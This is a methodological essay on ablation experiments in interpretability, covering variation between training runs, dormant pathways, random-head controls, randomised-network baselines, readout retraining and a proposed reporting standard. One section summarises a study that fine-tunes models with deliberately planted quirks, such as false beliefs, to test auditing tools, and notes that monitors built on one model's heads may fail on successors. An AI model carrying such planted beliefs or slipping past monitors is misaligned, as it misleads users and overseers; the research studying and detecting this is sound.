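Small networks take little enough compute to retrain hundreds of times. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, with 15 networks for each combination of depth, number of heads and amount of weight decay. A network could fit all the training data by checking either whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or whether its brackets are properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Strings such as "))((" satisfy only the first rule, so they can be used to test which rule a network follows.

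The ablation forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. On the unfamiliar strings, accuracy meant following the nesting rule, and the same ablation raised it in some networks and lowered it in others. Across networks, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of 0.24.

Much of the disagreement on unfamiliar strings depended on what kind of head a network had developed. Some heads attended to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and ablating them made networks follow the rule less. Other heads attended to violations or to valid positions depending on how the string ended, and ablating these made networks follow the rule more. Both kinds were more common in networks that followed the rule. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they used mean ablation and when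 they ablated one head at a time, so the pattern doesn't depend on one unusual replacement for the heads' outputs.

Another result resembles the effect of an untrained pathway. Some one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings, but not familiar ones, by the first bracket alone. This happened only in networks trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect a leftover circuit from early in training, which the network later learned to suppress only on familiar data. If they are right, a circuit with no detectable effect on normal inputs can survive training and control the output on other inputs. But new inputs triggered the behavior, rather than an ablation, and the researchers did not locate the circuit. Leftover circuits also can't explain everything in this study, because the heads that worked against the nesting rule became more common with weight decay.

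A study of recurrent networks found more agreement. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to take in a word as a sequence of sounds and repeat it. They then zeroed one unit at a time. In the main network, zeroing a unit usually left the error rate below 20%, but zeroing one particular unit raised it to as much as 80% because the network stopped before the end of the word.

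They then trained ten more networks from different seeds and reported strong consistency across them. An LSTM unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, so zero is not an extreme value, which may partly explain the consistency.

Averages over runs can hide an exception. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter criterion for small arithmetic networks. The researchers trained ten networks for every combination of learning rate and weight decay, and a combination passed their neuron-ablation test only if all ten kept perfect accuracy.

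### Agreement in development and in planted behaviour

A method that doesn't ablate anything gives closer agreement between runs. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters four times, changing the initial weights and the order of the data. For many tokens in context, they calculated 16 numbers, one per attention head. Each number is based on how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and indicates whether the head tends to promote or suppress that token.

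Two-dimensional maps of the tokens, drawn from these numbers, looked much alike across the four models. Numerals, word endings and repeated sequences were in corresponding regions, and the maps developed in similar ways during training. The similar overall shape is weak evidence that the models share an internal organisation, because a single direction accounted for about 95% of the variation in the main model. The matching positions of the token types are better evidence.

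This result is compatible with large differences under ablation. The method changes weights while the model processes normal text, and favours changes that keep the loss low. As long as a unit stays inactive on that text, its weights don't affect any of the 16 numbers.

Retraining can also mean fine-tuning the same pretrained model again. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with deliberately trained quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested four tools for identifying a quirk from a model's activations.

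The tools' success depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the quirk. One tool, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations, identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. Its success rate was 16.3% on new models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on the quirky models' outputs, although the new models showed the quirk about as often.

By contrast, changing the order of the training data made little difference. The researchers repeated the training with three orders, but only for the baking quirk. The tools had trouble finding that quirk with any training method, so the scores could not vary much. The repetitions also started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't test the effect of a new random initialisation. None of the four tools is an ablation, but the study shows that models that behave alike can still provide very different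 evidence to an interpretability method.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much of the variation between runs comes from untrained pathways. Retraining changes three things at once, each of which can alter an ablation's effect: what the component does, how the trained parts of the network rely on it, and how the untrained parts happen to respond to the ablation.

An experiment could separate out the contribution of dormant units, the clearest kind of untrained pathway:

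1. Train many models that differ only in the seed, and check that they perform equally well.
2. Ablate the same component in each and record the drop in performance. A whole layer would avoid the problem of matching heads.
3. Find later units that are silent on a large sample of normal text but become active under the ablation.
4. Hold these units silent and repeat the ablation.
5. Give the units new random weights, check that the model's normal loss stays the same, and repeat the ablation. Do this many times in each model.

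Silencing the units shows how much they add to or subtract from the drop in a particular model. The new random weights show how different the drop could have been if only the dormant units had started differently. If D is the drop, the share of the variance between runs that is due to these units is

share = average variance of D over redraws within a model / variance of D between training runs

In the toy network, silencing the second unit gives a drop of 3 in every run. Redrawing its weight from the five starting values within a single model reproduces 100% of the variance between runs. If the drop in a language model had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits between runs and 0.3 under redrawing, the share would be 0.09/0.25, or 36%.

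The formula assumes that the dormant weights are random and unrelated to the rest of the model. The new weights must therefore come from the same distribution as the initial ones, adjusted for any shrinkage from weight decay. A unit that was active early in training and later became inactive violates the assumption, because its weights are no longer random.

A first attempt wouldn't require training new models, because Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their models, including matched sets trained with Adam and AdamW. With 50 runs per architecture, a researcher could estimate the standard deviation of the drop to within about 10%, compared with about 35% for five runs. But the models use GELU, so few units will be exactly silent. The researcher would have to choose a threshold for counting a unit as silent and make sure that the selected units aren't needed for some rare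 kind of text.

The share would also be a minimum, because the experiment leaves out interference weights and trained parts that receive inputs outside their normal range. To include these, a researcher would have to vary all the weights in ways that don't change the normal loss, then ablate each variant. Wang, Baker and colleagues already sample nearby weights that keep the loss low, so their method could be a starting point.

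### When only one model matters

Someone who wants to understand a deployed model may see no reason to retrain it, because its users interact with only one set of weights and aren't affected by what another seed would have produced.

Measuring an ablation's effect in a single trained model is enough if the claim is about the intervention itself. Suppose a company plans to delete a head from a model to save computing time. Any accidental reaction of the remaining network to the missing head will also occur in the product, so the company only needs to measure the performance drop in that model.

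A finding about one model can be correct even if it doesn't hold in another training run. If the main disambiguating head is in layer 3 after one training run of Pythia-14M and in layer 4 after another, a correct description of the first model will be wrong for the second.

The objection fails when the ablation serves as evidence for what a component does in the intact model. In the first run of the toy network, a quarter of the drop comes from a dormant unit that plays no part in normal operation. Reanalysis can't reveal this, but comparing training runs or redrawing the dormant weights in the deployed model can. Redrawing the weights takes much less compute.

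Retraining also matters when part of the evidence comes from other models. An auditor may trust a tool because it found planted quirks in test models, but Szablewski and colleagues' results show that this success depends on how researchers trained those models. Retraining matters for deployed models too, because developers replace them. If a company builds a monitor around one head and then trains a successor from scratch, the head with the same number may do something else. The monitor's reliability then depends on how heads vary between training runs, which a study of one model can't measure.

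## Which controls separate a real effect from an accidental one?

An ablation can lower performance for reasons other than the loss of what the component computed. Removing almost anything else from the same layer might have done as much damage. The search method might find a "mechanism" in any network, even an untrained one. Or the answer might still be present, but in a form that later layers can't use. Researchers have a control for each of these explanations, but none tests for every accidental effect.

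### Removing random components from the same layers

In a matched-random ablation, researchers remove randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, taking the same number from the same layers as in the real ablation. They match the layers because some affect the output much more than others, and the number because removing more components usually does more damage. Mahale's comparison with random circuits depended on size in a similar way.

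Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that help it repeat a sequence of four words. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts, picked the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word, and tested them on 100 new prompts. New prompts matter because some heads rank highly partly by luck. Zeroing one of the five lowered that log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.051 for heads drawn from the same layers. None of 1,000 layer-matched draws reached 0.412.

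The five heads therefore matter more than their neighbours, but they may not specialise in copying. To test this, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on simple additions from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large. In a repeat with 500 prompts, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, and 27% of random sets matched it.

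### Why one draw is not enough

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the control itself varies. Each of the task's 2,000 sequences contains a random token A immediately followed by a random token B, and ends with a second A. Accuracy is the share of sequences for which B is the model's most likely next token. For the control, Xu zeroed one random draw of heads from the layers of the suspected copying circuit, and later tested eight more draws.

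| Model | Intact | First draw | Mean of eight more draws | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, zeroing the suspected circuit reduced accuracy from 4.05% to 0%, while zeroing the first random draw of heads from the same layers raised it to 36.05%. The most damaging of the later draws reduced it to 0.65%, a relative loss of 84%. Depending on the draw, a researcher who used only one would conclude either that the circuit is exceptional, because removing its neighbours helps, or that almost any heads in these layers are needed. Xu tested several explanations for the jump to 36% and found no consistent mechanism.

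In OLMo 1B the draws barely differed, so one would have been enough, but this became clear only after all nine. The range may also be narrow partly because of the measure. An accuracy of 1% is 20 correct sequences out of 2,000, so it can't fall much further. Huang found an extreme case of this with addition problems. GPT-2 small got 0% right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the log-probability of the right answer could still change.

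The number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B random draws have an effect at least as large as the circuit's, the usual estimate of the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With one draw of the control, p can't be lower than 0.5. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign, but with five the lowest possible p is still 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws.

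Testing a single random set of heads on more prompts doesn't show how much the result depends on which heads were drawn. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) studied models that listen to six speakers and describe what one of them talks about. Das made selected heads attend to one speaker, rather than ablating them, and measured how often the model then described that speaker. For a set of 29 heads in a model called Ultravox, the success rate was 0.383. Five layer-matched random sets scored between 0.008 and 0.650, so a single draw could have made the chosen heads look much better or much worse than chance. Most of the uncertainty came from which heads were drawn, and resampling the recordings would have given a confidence interval for only one random set. In another model, five random sets used as controls for 34 heads all scored between 0.133 and 0.158.

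The spread of random controls' scores also depends on the intervention. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested twelve sets of 100 heads in a model that answers questions about images. For two of the sets, blocking the heads' attention to the image lowered the probability of the right answer by 17 to 19 standard deviations more than the average for 250 layer-matched random sets. But when they used the heads to direct the model's attention to a chosen part of an image, none of the twelve sets clearly beat its random controls. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, while the chosen sets scored from about −0.3 to +0.17.

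### What a matched control leaves open

Sometimes there aren't enough other heads to draw from. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of how a language model reasons through mathematics problems, ablated up to 512 heads, and in some layers its method selected more than half of the heads. If it selected 60% of a layer, the control used the 60% with the lowest scores instead of a random sample, so a fifth of the layer's heads were in both sets.

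The control also has to match the ablation it is compared with. Xu trained a small model six times on a task of recalling a code word. In one run, four heads in the first layer were necessary, and removing four others from that layer had no effect. Xu then zeroed the heads with the same numbers in a second run. Accuracy fell from 0.526 to 0.251, and Xu concluded that both runs use these four heads. But the random control for the second run came from the last two layers. Since head numbers have no meaning across runs, it seems more likely that removing many other sets of four heads from that first layer would have done similar damage. A control drawn from the first layer could test this.

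A matched control doesn't catch every programming error either. Huang found code that zeroed a head's share of the attention output after the model had mixed the heads together, so it removed a slice of every head's contribution. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (correlation 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. If the random control had used the same faulty code, the chosen slices would probably still have beaten the random ones, because they were chosen for their large effects.

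For untrained pathways, the most important limit of a random control is that it measures the effect of removing components other than the one being studied. Suppose the toy network with the silent unit had a second component in the same layer, whose output the silent unit didn't read. Zeroing the second component would never activate the silent unit, so the control would show no accidental response in any training run. Zeroing the original component would still cause a drop of anywhere from 2 to 4, depending on the run.

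Matching heads by output size as well as by layer would help a little, since ablating a head with a larger output also moves later layers further from their normal state. Kadir and Sonntag controlled for attention in a similar way, comparing their sets with random heads that attended to the image just as much, and the effects of masking remained. But a dormant pathway that responds to one particular head can produce an effect that survives any control of this kind.

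### Running the method on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. It proposes testing every finding against an explicit alternative. Researchers apply the whole method, including any search, to many randomised versions of the network, then use the formula for p above to calculate how often these score at least as well as the trained one.

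The paper shows this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But none of them did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

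Random layers scramble their input but preserve much of its information. Different words enter as different vectors, which usually still differ after several random transformations. A probe can then learn that "quickly" is an adverb from the word's identity, even if the network has learned nothing about grammar. Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance therefore credits the network with information that was already in its input.

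The right kind of randomisation depends on the question. In a test of whether Pythia-160M encodes where places are, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. That figure fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The comparison shows what the layers add to the word vectors, whereas randomising everything would have mixed the two contributions. Researchers can also rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or randomise a single block, as Makelov and colleagues did with an MLP layer.

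Some methods pass the untrained-model test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in the individual dimensions of language models. The same search found none in untrained versions of two models and 11 in an untrained version of a third, Mistral 7B. The paper used only one random initialisation per model, so it doesn't show how much these counts vary between initialisations.

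The test is harder to apply to ablations because an untrained network can't do the task, so it has no performance for an ablation to reduce. Researchers can still check whether their search finds a small circuit that reproduces the untrained network's output. If that circuit does so about as well as the one found in the trained network, a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of what training produced.

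### Many explanations for one network

Testing a method on randomised networks can show that it finds structure in any network. This test doesn't help when a trained network supports several explanations equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The researchers tried every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the ways each subnetwork's units could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, while still fitting the activations. They found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per subnetwork. They also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for units that behaved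 like each algorithm's steps under activation patching. They found another 159 perfect matches this way, with at least one for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations contradict one another. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. The researchers also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

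Some of the readings counted differ only slightly, but these differences can matter for ablation. In another XOR network, the researchers list two readings that differ only in the last unit. In one, the unit outputs 1 whenever its first input is 0, while in the other, its second input must also be 1. The readings disagree only when both of the unit's inputs are 0, which none of the network's four possible inputs produces. An ablation could create that state, but the network was never trained on what to do there.

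A question about a network is non-identifiable if two or more permitted explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by setting everything outside them to 0. The circuit with only A, the one with only B and the one with both all work perfectly. More data won't distinguish them, and choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

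Setting one unit to 1 while X is 0 does separate the circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result.

However, these interventions make A and B differ, which never happens in normal use. Another training run could produce a network that outputs 1 only if both units are 1. It would give the same answers on every input, but setting A to 0 would make its output wrong whenever X is 1. The extra interventions correctly identify how each network combines A and B, but the training task didn't determine which of the two rules a run would learn.

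These examples are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### Why a random network is a poor model of untrained pathways

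A randomly initialised network doesn't fully show what the untrained parts of a trained network do, because those parts receive structured inputs from trained layers and pass their outputs to other trained layers. A small accidental signal may resemble something that the later layers respond to strongly, which is less likely when those layers are random. Interference weights are by-products of training, so a random network doesn't have them in the same form. It also has no trained parts that could be pushed outside their normal range.

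The toy network shows how misleading the comparison can be. Its output is w·h + v·ReLU(1 − h). Training sets w to 1 and leaves v at one of five starting values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For the random networks, keep h at 3 and draw both w and v from those five values. Zeroing h then lowers the output by

3w − v

Of the 25 combinations, one gives a drop of at least 4, three give at least 3 and seven give at least 2. The trained network with v = −1 has a drop of 4, which only 4% of the random networks match, so it would be significant at the usual 5% level. The other four trained networks would not. Yet the component contributes 3 in all five, and the network that passes is the one whose dormant unit inflates the drop most.

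Redrawing only the dormant weights avoids this problem but, unlike randomising the whole network, requires researchers to identify those weights first.

### Retraining the readout

An ablation may leave the information needed for the answer in the network but change its form, so that the readout, the layer that turns the final activations into an answer, no longer decodes it correctly. To test this, researchers can keep the ablation in place and retrain only the readout. If performance returns, the ablated network still contained enough information to do the task.

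Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, used this control on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal state. They added a module inspired by the cerebellum, a brain region involved in coordinating movement, that adds a learned signal to each state update. The network learned two tasks on sequences of zeros and ones. In the matching task, it outputs whether the last digit equals the one N − 1 steps earlier. In the parity task, it outputs whether the last N digits contain an odd number of ones.

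After training, the researchers set the module's signal to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points on matching and 45 on parity, leaving parity accuracy near the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining the readout restored part of the accuracy on matching, mainly for larger N, and very little on parity. The results come from three training runs.

The failure to recover makes a simple mismatch with the readout unlikely. In a separate test, Voce and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the ablated network's final state. These scored 0.58 for matching and 0.67 for parity, each at a single difficulty level, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The final state therefore kept some information that a linear readout could use, but not much. Both tests would miss information in a more complicated form.

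Retraining the readout also can't repair a mismatch earlier in the network. The recurrent part learned its weights while the module was adding its signal. Without that signal, each update starts from an unusual state and passes another unusual state to the next step. Readout retraining can't show whether the module was computing part of the answer or mainly keeping the recurrent part within its normal range. A mean ablation of the module's signal would be a useful comparison. Hidden-Pathway Contribution offers another way to examine intermediate layers, by restricting their activity instead of retraining anything.

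A successful recovery would be harder to interpret than a failure. Suppose two units, a and c, both carry the right answer x, and the trained readout computes

output = 1·a + 0·c

The intact network depends entirely on a, so zeroing a destroys the output. Retraining the readout changes the weight on c from 0 to 1, which restores perfect performance through a route the network had never used. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this recovery that the ablation had only caused a mismatch and that a was never essential.

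Networks can learn a lot using features that no longer change. In one version of their model, Voce and colleagues froze the recurrent part after the easiest level, N = 2, and then trained only the module and the readout. The model still mastered the matching task up to an average of N = 29, compared with about 35 when everything could learn. The module did much of that learning, so a readout alone would probably achieve less. But a large model has many more activations for a readout to combine, so a substitute is easier to find.

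A useful control would be to train the same kind of readout on an untrained network of the same size, with the same data and number of steps. If it reached a similar accuracy, the recovery after an ablation would mostly reflect what a readout can learn from almost any set of features. If it did much worse, the ablated network must have kept something it had learned in training, although the intact model might still have relied on the component that was removed.

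## What should a study that relies on ablation report?

An ablation result depends on the replacement value, the prompts, the controls and sometimes the training run, so readers can judge it only if researchers report all of these. Interpretability has no agreed standard for reporting them, so this section proposes one. It uses Méloux and colleagues' threshold for a stable circuit and Mahale's threshold for agreement between analyses, and it requires more evidence for broader claims.

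### Earlier proposals

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary audit of a study that used activation patching. The study looked for the components that lead a model to flag short patient descriptions suggesting a heart attack. The auditors find no fault with the prompts, the baselines or the code, and they reproduce the main results. But the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the gap between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have a negligible or negative effect, and the study's central claim fails.

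In *Position*, their audit of causal claims, Lin and Liu propose that authors list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. For patching, one such assumption is "pathway exclusivity", meaning that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. None of the ten papers whose main text they searched had a section for such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had such a section.

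Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist. Researchers state what they measured, what kind of evidence their method provides and what kind their claim needs. If the claim needs more than the method provides, they revise the claim or the method. They also list the explanations they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the claim stops applying.

These proposals cover many interpretability methods, so they leave open how many replacement values, random draws or training runs an ablation study needs.

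### Claims about one model

A claim about how well a model performs without a certain head needs only that measurement. If researchers claim that a trained model *uses* a component for some behaviour, they should report:

- the exact replacement value and the reason for choosing it;
- the results under at least two other replacement values;
- the spread of the effect over inputs;
- the effects of ablating random components from the same layers, with every draw shown;
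- a check for later activity outside its natural range.

Researchers should describe the replacement value precisely enough for someone else to compute the same numbers. For a mean, they should state which texts they averaged over and whether they averaged separately for each token position. They should also explain why they chose the value, because zero ablation and mean ablation remove different information. Ideally, they choose it before they see any results. Mahale published an analysis plan before the main experiment and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, so that neither result could later look like a surprise.

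If three replacement values give similar results, the effect probably doesn't depend on one value's peculiarities. If they disagree, researchers should report all three results and limit the claim to what the chosen value tests. If the intervention has an adjustable strength, they should also compare results across strengths. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors at nine strengths between 0.01 and 5. The overlap between the resulting circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2, so a study using only that strength could have produced unrepresentative results.

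A study should report how much the effect varies across inputs, including the standard deviation and the share of inputs on which the effect has the opposite sign from the average. An average drop of 1 logit could mean a drop of 1 on every prompt, or a drop of 10 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest.

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 random draws, but sometimes there are fewer than 19 alternatives to draw from. A head in a layer of 12 has only 11 neighbours, so even if it has the largest effect, its p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08. In that case, researchers should ablate all 12 heads and report the head's rank.

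For the range check, researchers record each later neuron's lowest and highest value on n normal inputs, then count how many neurons leave this range after the ablation. They need the same count for new normal inputs, because some neurons will leave the range by chance. If the inputs are independent samples from the same source, the probability for each neuron is

2/(n + 1)

Even without ablation, a typical new input will put about four of 20,000 later neurons outside the ranges recorded on 10,000 inputs. Researchers should repeat the ablation while holding the later neurons within their recorded ranges, and report how much the drop in performance changes. A small change doesn't rule out effects from unusual combinations of normal values, or effects that run through attention.

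### Additional rules for circuits

A study that reports a circuit should also report how much the circuit changes under resampling. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 between the resulting circuits. They call the 0.8 threshold tentative and want the field to discuss it. If the index is lower, researchers should warn readers that the circuit's structure is unreliable.

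The threshold is hard to meet, since the average over all models and tasks in the paper's own bootstrap test was only 0.561. But a very small circuit can meet it easily, for example if it consists of one connection that is far stronger than all the others. The index also weights all connections equally, so a circuit with a stable core can fail because the weak connections around it change. Researchers should therefore report the index together with the circuit's size and the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one.

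Mahale's rule applies to the conclusion that researchers draw from a circuit, and is most useful when someone else will rely on it, such as a regulator. It has five steps:

1. List every analysis choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim. It has to give the same claim for the same circuit every time, so a language model can't do this step.
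3. Run the analyses and calculate the share that lead to the most common claim.
4. Accept the claim at tolerance α only if this share is at least 1 − α.
5. Report the share, the rate of disagreement, and how many analyses gave no result for each option.

Mahale tested required shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The names circuit fell below all three, and even a much simpler statement, with only two possible versions, reached 73%.

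A regulator can apply this rule without deciding which analysis is correct. However, the people making the claim write the list of defensible analyses, and they can raise the share by leaving some out. The citations make this harder, but reviewers should still look for missing analyses.

Standardising the ablation method alone would not have resolved the disagreements in Mahale's data. Among analyses that shared an ablation method, 70.1% of pairs still led to different claims, compared with 73.2% overall. This was true even though the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for about 79% of the variation in circuit size on a logarithmic scale.

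### Claims about a class of models

Researchers who claim that models trained in a certain way use a component need to repeat the training. They should show the result of every run, because an average can hide a run in which the effect disappears or reverses. They also need a fixed rule for finding the component in each run, and evidence that the resulting models perform about equally well.

Suppose there are R training runs and the researchers test each on N fresh inputs. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the average drop between runs, and σ_input the standard deviation between inputs within a run. The overall average then has a standard error of

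√(σ²_run / R + σ²_input / (R·N))

Only the second term contains N, so adding inputs can't reduce the error that comes from variation between runs. If σ_run is 0.8 and σ_input is 2, a study of one model with 10,000 inputs would report a standard error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02. But if its result is used as an estimate for the whole class of models, the standard error is about 0.80. Ten runs with 100 inputs each would reduce that to 0.26, with a tenth as many inputs in total.

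The five drops from the toy network with the silent unit, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.79. All five come from the same input, so they contain only variation between runs. With so few runs, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, and a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.776 from the t-distribution instead of the usual 1.96:

- for the mean over all possible runs: 3 ± 2.776 × 0.79 × √(1/5), or about 2.0 to 4.0;
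- for one new run: 3 ± 2.776 × 0.79 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.6 to 5.4.

Both intervals assume that the drops roughly follow a normal distribution, which five values can't confirm. A company that plans to train a successor and wants to predict how the same ablation will affect it needs the interval for a new run. Reporting only the interval for the mean would make the effect on the successor look much more predictable than it is.

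With the same standard deviation, more runs would change the intervals as follows:

| Training runs | Mean over all runs | One new run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 1.96 | ± 3.93 |
| 5 | ± 0.98 | ± 2.40 |
| 10 | ± 0.57 | ± 1.88 |
| 20 | ± 0.37 | ± 1.70 |

As runs are added, the interval for the mean keeps shrinking, but the interval for a new run can't fall below about ± 1.55 because the runs themselves differ. Five runs are a reasonable minimum, since going from three to five halves the interval for the mean.

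In a real study, researchers can calculate these intervals from the standard deviation of the run averages. It already includes the noise from the inputs, so they don't have to estimate σ_run and σ_input separately. To estimate σ²_run on its own, they can subtract σ²_input/N from the variance of the run averages.

The formula changes if every run gets the same inputs. An unusually easy set of prompts then affects all runs alike, and more runs won't average this out. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap for this case. It samples training runs and test inputs separately, both with replacement, and calculates the result for that combination. Over many repetitions, the spread of the results reflects both sources of variation. With few runs, though, the interval can be too narrow. Resampling the five drops above gives an interval of 2.4 to 3.6 for the mean, compared with 2.0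 to 4.0 from the t-distribution.

### When retraining costs too much

The substitute that needs the least compute is a set of models that someone else has already retrained. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, which gives ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It finds language model training largely stable across seeds, but the exceptions are a good reason to report the result for every run.

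Researchers can also train small models themselves. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on the code-word task from six seeds. The method picked out heads in the first of eight layers in one run and in the last three layers in the other five. A researcher who had studied only that one run would have expected the mechanism at the wrong end of the network in the others. Small models can reveal this kind of variation between runs, but they can't be used to estimate σ_run for a large model. The runs also have to be comparable. Xu's first run had an accuracy of at least 84% at every checkpoint tested, while the second had only 53% at the checkpoint where Xu ablated its heads, so some of their differences may reflect how far each had learned the task.

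Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are a much weaker substitute for independent training runs, because they share most of their history. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes five copies of the toy network whose silent unit has a weight of −1, using more data of the same kind. The unit stays silent, so without weight decay its weight stays at −1 in every copy. Zero ablation then causes a drop of 4 in all five. The standard deviation is zero, so the result looks reproducible, even though the average drop over independent training runs is 3. Fine-tuned copies can show that an effect survives further training, but researchers should not use them to estimate variation between seeds.

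If none of this is possible, the researchers can make a narrower claim, such as "The released checkpoint uses these heads on these prompts", which requires no second training run. For a very large model, this will often be the only affordable option.

### A filled-in report

The table shows a possible report for an invented study. A language model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The researchers believe that two heads in layer 6 help it decide whether to close a bracket with ")" or "]". They measure the correct bracket's logit minus the wrong bracket's logit.

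| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Models trained with this recipe use information from two heads to choose the closing bracket. |
| Model and test | Final checkpoint, 150 million parameters; 1,000 new English prompts; average lead 4.1 |
| Rule for finding the heads | The two heads, in any layer, that attend most to the opening bracket on 500 other prompts; fixed in advance |
| Replacement value | Each head's mean over 5,000 prompts with an open bracket, separately for each token position |
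| Reason | Keeps the signal that a bracket is open but removes which kind it is |
| Average drop in the lead | Mean 1.8; values from other prompts 2.1; zero 2.9 |
| Spread over inputs, mean ablation | Standard deviation 1.1; the lead grew on 5% of prompts |
| Random heads, mean ablation | All 45 pairs of the other ten heads in layer 6; drops from −0.2 to 0.7; p = 1/46, or 0.02 |
| Later neurons outside their range | New normal prompts 0.02%; mean ablation 0.03%; zero ablation 1.9% |
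| Drop with later neurons held in range | Mean 1.7; zero 2.0 |
| Training runs, mean ablation | Five seeds, all 97–98% accurate; drops of 1.8, 1.5, 2.3, 0.9 and 2.0 |
| 95% intervals | Mean over runs 1.0 to 2.4; one new run 0.1 to 3.3 |
| Not tested | Brackets in computer code; larger models; unusual combinations of normal neuron values |
| What would weaken the claim | Other training runs in which mean ablation has no effect |

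Zero ablation makes the heads look about 60% more important than mean ablation does. Most of this difference disappears when the researchers hold later neurons within their normal range, which suggests that zeroing the heads disrupts the later layers as well as removing information. The drop in the fourth training run is only half that in the released model. The average alone would not show this difference or how close the interval for a new run comes to zero.

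The p-value comes only from the released model. The researchers would have to repeat the random control in the other four runs before claiming that the heads stand out from their neighbours there too.

### Wording the result

Researchers can word a conclusion more strongly than their experiment supports. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. In their scheme, an ablation supports "ablating these heads degrades performance", while "these heads perform the task" and "the circuit" go beyond what it shows. The estimate is rough because language models rated the claims, and seven models given identical instructions put the share of overstated claims between 34% and 66%.

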